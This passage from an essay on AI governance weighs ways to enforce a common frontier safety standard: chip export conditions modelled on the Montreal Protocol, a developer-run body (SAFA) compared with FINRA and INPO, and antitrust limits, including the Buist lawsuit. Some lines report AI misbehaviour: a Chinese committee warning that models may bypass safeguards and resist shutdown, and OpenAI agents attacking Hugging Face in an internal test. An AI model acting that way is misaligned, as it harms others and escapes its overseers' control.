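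This is a welcome change from a company that built its reputation on open releases. But the condition applies to models at the frontier, and DeepSeek usually trails it. A model that equals what American companies restricted six months earlier might not count as a frontier model. DeepSeek also does the analysis itself, and Actualno describes the resulting margin as documented internally. Past practice gives some reason for doubt, because the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies.

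Only the Chinese government has real power to enforce rules on Chinese AI developers. It already requires public chatbots to be registered and regulates their output. Its rules have mostly not covered models published abroad, but in September 2026 a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models might bypass their safeguards and resist being shut down. Beijing could unilaterally order its developers to test models before publishing them.

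It might do so for its own safety, or in exchange for something. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's hospitals, the first country could use the channel to say quickly that it had not intended an attack, but the channel does not commit either side to test anything.

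### Chips as a penalty

The United States does control exports of advanced AI chips, which Chinese developers need. It has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022, although it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a fairly powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Chinese companies have also used chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator may also need a licence for chips it already has if it starts using them for such a customer. Members of both parties want to add stricter limits to the annual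 defence bill. As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips, but the House had passed its version of the bill without a comparable provision.

The controls have probably helped to keep Chinese developers behind, but they are hard to enforce. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

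US export controls on chips do not make any developer train models more safely, because they apply to Chinese companies based on where those companies are located. DeepSeek did not gain access to more chips by publishing its new safety policy, and it would not have lost access by publishing a dangerous model instead. To encourage a common standard, the United States would have to make access to chips depend on how developers behave.

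### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Governments have successfully linked trade to conduct before. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Every country benefited when others gave up CFCs but could save money by continuing to use them itself. In September 1987, twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut production and use of CFCs.

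The Montreal Protocol could have driven CFC production to countries that had not joined. To prevent this, its members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and an amendment banned exports to them from 1993. Members also stopped importing non-members' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs.

As a simplified example of why this mattered, suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying out, but would lose $100 million if it could not trade in these goods with anyone. When members account for 30 per cent of the market, staying out costs it $30 million in trade, which is still less than it saves. When they account for 60 per cent, it loses $60 million and does better by joining. Each country that joins makes staying out more expensive for the rest, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game, where joining is the better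 choice once enough others have joined.

The Montreal Protocol was designed to take effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so that no country would have to give up CFCs almost alone.

Countries also had reasons to join besides the trade limits. The United States expected to prevent so much skin cancer that acting alone might have been worth the cost, and chemical companies were developing substitutes that they hoped to sell. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Members rarely had to use the trade limits against a serious holdout, so nobody can say exactly how much the limits contributed, but countries that depended on trade had good reason to take them seriously.

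The treaty also let a country that had not joined keep trading if it proved to the members that it was following the rules. The penalty therefore depended on a country's conduct rather than its membership.

An AI agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol would probably restrict trade in chips and cloud computing, as the protocol restricted trade in CFCs. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply most of what a frontier developer needs to build a large data centre. If these countries agreed to sell only to developers that met a common safety standard, a company outside the agreement would fall behind. The countries would have to apply the same condition to American developers, and offer Chinese companies that met it the chips they cannot buy today. Some developers would need money or extra time to comply, as poorer countries did under the 1987 protocol.

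Checking compliance would be harder than it was for CFCs. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that someone was producing a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, the authorities there acted, and emissions fell. But no instrument can detect from a distance that a developer has skipped its safety tests. The Montreal parties had a similar problem with products made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. They considered banning these products but decided in 1993 that it was not feasible, because the products looked the same whether or not CFCs had been used. An answer from a carelessly trained model likewise looks the same as one from a carefully trained model. Suppliers would need inspectors inside the developers, including Chinese ones, and China would expect to place its own inspectors inside developers in California.

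Open-weight models would be harder to control than CFCs, because a model has to cross a border only once and can then be copied. Smugglers sold illegal CFCs in the 1990s, but they had to keep bringing in new supplies, which customs officers could seize.

The offer would also lose value to China as it builds its own chip industry. Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips, so a bargain is conceivable, but Washington would have to allow sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies that passed its safety tests. The amendment before the Senate would forbid some of those sales even if the company had passed.

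## A standard set by the developers themselves

No government has yet written a common safety standard for all frontier developers, so three leading companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to write one themselves. They could agree on a deadline without waiting for Congress, but they would need a way to penalise a member that missed it. Because they compete for the same customers, they would also have to avoid breaking antitrust law.

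### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

A single company can set itself a deadline much more easily, but it can also cancel that deadline. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise with ones that depend partly on what rivals do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

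In the earlier worked example, the old pledge amounted to accepting the payoff of minus 10 if necessary. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never had to pause under it, so nobody learned whether it would keep the pledge. Rivals could not safely have relied on it anyway, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy as soon as following it hurt the company.

The new policy is more candid, and a conditional promise can still be useful. If two developers each promise to pause provided the other does, both can pause once someone shows each what the other is doing. But neither promise requires a developer to pause first. A joint body could collect such promises, set one date for them all to take effect, and check who had kept to it.

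### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before their public release. He wanted US government backing and suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from the same month that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog of this kind.

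Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He plans to spend more time on policy, but other executives will probably have to commit Google to whatever he proposes.

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, called first for embedded evaluators, then for frontier companies to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of development, and finally for governments worldwide to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step a company can take without its rivals. To make coordination possible, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google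 made illegal deal*.

Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day and linked it to his own proposal. The two plans overlap, but they differ in a way that matters a great deal in antitrust law. Coordination on pace limits how fast each company can build models, while a body that tests finished models does not.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. Most of what is known about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), including its tentative name, comes from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information for its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Other outlets repeated the report, and Stan noted that her publication had not verified it.

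According to those sources, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs tests, but some in the group thought it had too few resources, according to 李's summary of the report. The group had discussed several well-known people for the top jobs, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not formally approached all of them. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He may be well qualified, but critics would ask whether he could judge OpenAI independently.

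Membership was also undecided. The sources did not expect SAFA to cover Meta or many open-weight developers in its first round of assessments, but it might later if their models passed a capability threshold. SAFA would set that threshold, so three companies could end up deciding which of their rivals had to be tested.

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December, when the signatories of the Accord agreed to coordinate through the older Frontier Model Forum. The companies may have changed their plans, or the two efforts may have been separate. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by setting up another organisation.

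### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by the brokerage firms it regulates. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel them. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for failings that included giving customers misleading information.

Firms accept these penalties because leaving would usually end their business. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court provisionally stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not lawfully put a company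 out of business without government review.

Brokers could legally stay outside FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. But a 1938 law let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another. If members could buy a newly issued share for $19 and sell it to the public for $20, an outsider would have to pay $20 and could make no profit by reselling at that price. Many firms therefore had a good reason to join long before they were required to.

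SAFA could not easily copy that discount. Brokers constantly buy from one another, but AI developers buy little from their rivals except computing power, mainly from Google.

FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the largest in history, even though he had been a senior figure in the brokers' association and his firm was a member for decades. FINRA later pointed out that it had no authority to inspect the investment-advice business where he committed the fraud. SAFA would have a similar gap if it looked only at models awaiting release, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

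### What made nuclear operators listen

The American nuclear industry set up its own regulator, though no law required companies to join. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors are on loan from other plants, so they know what good work looks like. INPO keeps each plant's grade from the public, but it presents the grades to the chief executives of all the companies at a meeting they attend together. An executive whose plant comes last has to explain the result to the others, whose businesses could be ruined by an accident at his plant.

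That pressure was sometimes too weak. INPO complained for years about the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then severely criticised the owner, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. The owner made drastic changes only after the NRC had stopped it from selling power.

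Insurance added a smaller and steadier penalty. A mutual insurer owned by the power companies requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when setting premiums. A poor grade therefore costs a plant money even if the NRC never intervenes.

The power companies could also share information more safely than AI developers can. In 1979 most had a local monopoly and could pass their costs on to customers, so one company lost nothing by showing another how it trained its staff. A Google engineer inspecting OpenAI might learn when its next model was due. SAFA would therefore need its own inspectors, and it could not present detailed results to a meeting of rival chief executives without revealing which company was ahead.

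### A member that fails and a rival that stays out

There is no public explanation of what SAFA would do if a member released a model that had failed its tests. It could publish the failure or expel the member. Either would embarrass the developer, but it could keep selling the model, because it does not need SAFA's approval to do business the way a broker needs FINRA's.

The members could create a penalty by contract. Suppose each deposits $1 billion with an independent trustee and loses it if auditors find it has broken the standard. A developer that could gain $600 million by skipping a test would keep its promise if it thought the auditors were more than 60 per cent likely to catch it. This would hold the three founders to a common date better than their separate promises do. But each member would have to trust the auditors' judgment with $1 billion at stake, and the members would have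 to agree in advance on what counts as a breach.

A deposit would not affect Meta, because Meta would not pay one. ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products. The standard could still survive without Meta. If Meta's best model is six months behind, members will lose little business to it by taking two weeks to run tests. If Meta catches up, they may lose customers by taking that long, and they will be tempted to shorten the tests.

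The founders might instead ask others to put pressure on Meta, for example by getting cloud companies to refuse service to developers without a SAFA certificate. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in 1961, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*. A manufacturer said that a gas industry association had arbitrarily refused its burner a seal of approval after tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies would not supply gas to anyone using the burner. The Court let the manufacturer's antitrust claim go ahead. Such refusals would give developers a strong reason to get SAFA's certificate, but they would also expose the companies involved to the greatest legal risk.

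### When safety cooperation becomes collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't cover decisions a company makes alone, so Anthropic can slow down by itself without violating it. Judges condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering whether they did any good. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits to it.

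Suppose two developers agree to run the same two-week test of cyberattack capability and publish the results. Each still decides what to build, and the better-prepared one may reach the market first. Customers can compare the models more easily. A court would almost certainly judge the agreement under the rule of reason, and the developers would have a good defence.

Now suppose they agree that neither will release anything better than today's models for six months. Customers get no improvement during that time, and neither company can win business by releasing a better model first. This looks much more like an agreement to limit output, which courts have long treated as severely as price-fixing.

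A promise not to release any model that fails the shared test is harder to classify. It delays only models with a known problem and lets companies fix them quickly. But the companies that write the test also decide how long a rival must wait. A common safety standard needs some rule like this, because a test that nobody has to pass may change little.

Developers who defended a slowdown on safety grounds would face an unfavourable precedent in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. In its view, Congress had already chosen competition, so anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous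 must make that case to Congress. Developers could reply that an AI disaster might be far worse than a collapsed building, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the danger.

Even an ordinary product standard can lead to liability if the companies setting it abuse the process. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a private text that many states and cities adopt as law. The association that publishes the code was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a maker of plastic tubing. The jury had put the company's lost profits at $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The Court accepted that private standards can help consumers, but only if the body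 setting them decides on the merits and prevents interested members from biasing the result.

Congress has given standards bodies limited antitrust protection. A 1984 statute on joint research, extended to standards bodies in 2004, requires courts to use the rule of reason for the activities it covers. A body that notifies the antitrust agencies is generally liable only for actual damages, instead of three times that amount. So if SAFA unlawfully cost a developer $100 million in sales, SAFA would owe $100 million rather than $300 million. To qualify, SAFA would need open procedures, a balance of interests, fair hearings, an appeals process and decisions by consensus.

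The statute's standards provisions protect the standards body but not the companies that take part in it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could get some protection by separately registering a joint research project on better tests. But the statute generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, as a joint slowdown would.

Companies face much less legal risk when they jointly ask the government for a law, because courts protect lobbying even when the law would hurt competitors.

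### Buist v. Anthropic

These questions reached a court within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's xAI) in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order ending the agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

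The complaint alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. Amodei proposed coordination and wrote that it would need a waiver. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed his essay the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct might be illegal.

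That argument could discourage companies from asking whether a safety plan is lawful, which would be bad. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety worries are fake, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking Congress or federal agencies for regulation. They object that, without a law, competitors decided among themselves "that competition is too dangerous". The engineers' society lost in 1978 on much the same point.

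The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed and that subscribers lost something because of it. Public statements have endorsed a slower pace, but none set a speed or a date, so they don't show an agreement on how slow to go. A delay at OpenAI would not by itself prove a deal either, because OpenAI had its own reason to pause some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On the public evidence, the case looks weak against a shared testing body and somewhat stronger against coordination on pace.

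The suit was still going in November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Four days earlier, nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The developers were therefore being sued both for allegedly slowing down together and for not stopping. The two demands are compatible, because a company that slows down under a court order has not made a deal with its rivals.

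### An exemption or a letter

Companies that are unsure what the law allows may avoid even useful cooperation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill meant to prevent this. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have also proposed protection for cooperation on AI safety. By mid-September, senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). According to the complaint in Buist, filed on 18 September, Congress had enacted no exemption, and in mid-November antitrust experts were still debating whether it should.

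PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies questioned whether Amodei's proposed waiver would strengthen the largest developers. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spoke of "moat-digging", meaning that leading companies may support safety rules to keep challengers out. The FTC would help decide how far developers could cooperate, so they have good reason to take the remark seriously.

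Most of the antitrust experts whose anonymous answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge their proposed plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. In 2014 the two agencies gave similar reassurance in a joint statement that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing technical information about cyberattacks. That statement would cover a good part of incident reporting.

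But a letter states only what the department intends to do, so it wouldn't stop consumers from bringing a case like Buist. It also can't overrule the Supreme Court, and another of the Chamber's experts thought the engineers' case might forbid agencies and courts to accept less competition in return for more safety. A letter is probably enough for shared tests and incident reports, which can be defended as improving competition. The companies would need something stronger for an agreement on pace.

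Congress has already created one possible route in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors to meet a threat to national defence. Companies that follow the agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the antitrust authorities review the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate companies supplying medical equipment during the pandemic. An AI agreement made this way would come close to the mediation Amodei asked for, without a new law. But it would require an administration willing to sponsor a slowdown, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times.

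### Whether the standard would shut out smaller developers

Aidan Gomez has accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel", but he seems to object more to who controls the standard than to what it contains, since his smaller company, Cohere, signed the Paris pledge in November. BetaKit reported that the pledge's signatories also promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

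Even a well-meant standard can favour large companies, because much of the cost of complying does not depend on sales. Suppose testing and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The smaller company might give up training advanced models, leaving the larger ones with one fewer rival.

Supporters can reply that danger depends on what a model can do, not on who made it. A small company's model could help someone attack a hospital just as well as Google's could. The standard also wouldn't apply to most small companies if it covered only models near the frontier, since training one costs far more than $20 million. This is a good answer to the charge that any standard shields large developers from competition, but a weaker defence of a standard whose threshold the three founders can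 change.

Open-weight developers cannot withdraw a model once they have published it, so a standard that required every developer to be able to do so would in effect ban open-weight releases above the threshold. A fairer rule would be based on how much harm a model could do after someone had removed its safeguards. Some open-weight models would fail, which would hurt the researchers and small businesses that rely on them. But the decision would depend on evidence about each model, so a harmless open-weight model could pass.

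SAFA could be designed to reduce these problems. Members could pay fees in proportion to their AI revenue, with free testing for small developers that reach the threshold. At 0.1 per cent, the company earning $20 billion would still pay $20 million, while the one earning $100 million would pay $100,000. Non-members should be able to get a certificate on the same terms as members. An outside panel could hear appeals and publish its reasons. SAFA's staff could keep each company's unreleased results and launch dates secret from the others, which would also make SAFA harder to use for collusion. Many of these features overlap with what the 2004 law requires of a standards body, so adopting them would give SAFA some legal protection.

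Deciding who votes is harder. If the three founders hold most of the votes, they can write tests that suit their own products. If any company can join and vote, opponents can pack the meeting, as the steel-tube makers did. A board on which most members have no financial stake in any developer would avoid both problems, provided the founders could not choose or dismiss those members. The board would also need enough independent technical staff to understand the tests, and secure funding, since a board that had to ask Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for money each year would find it hard to fail one of their models.
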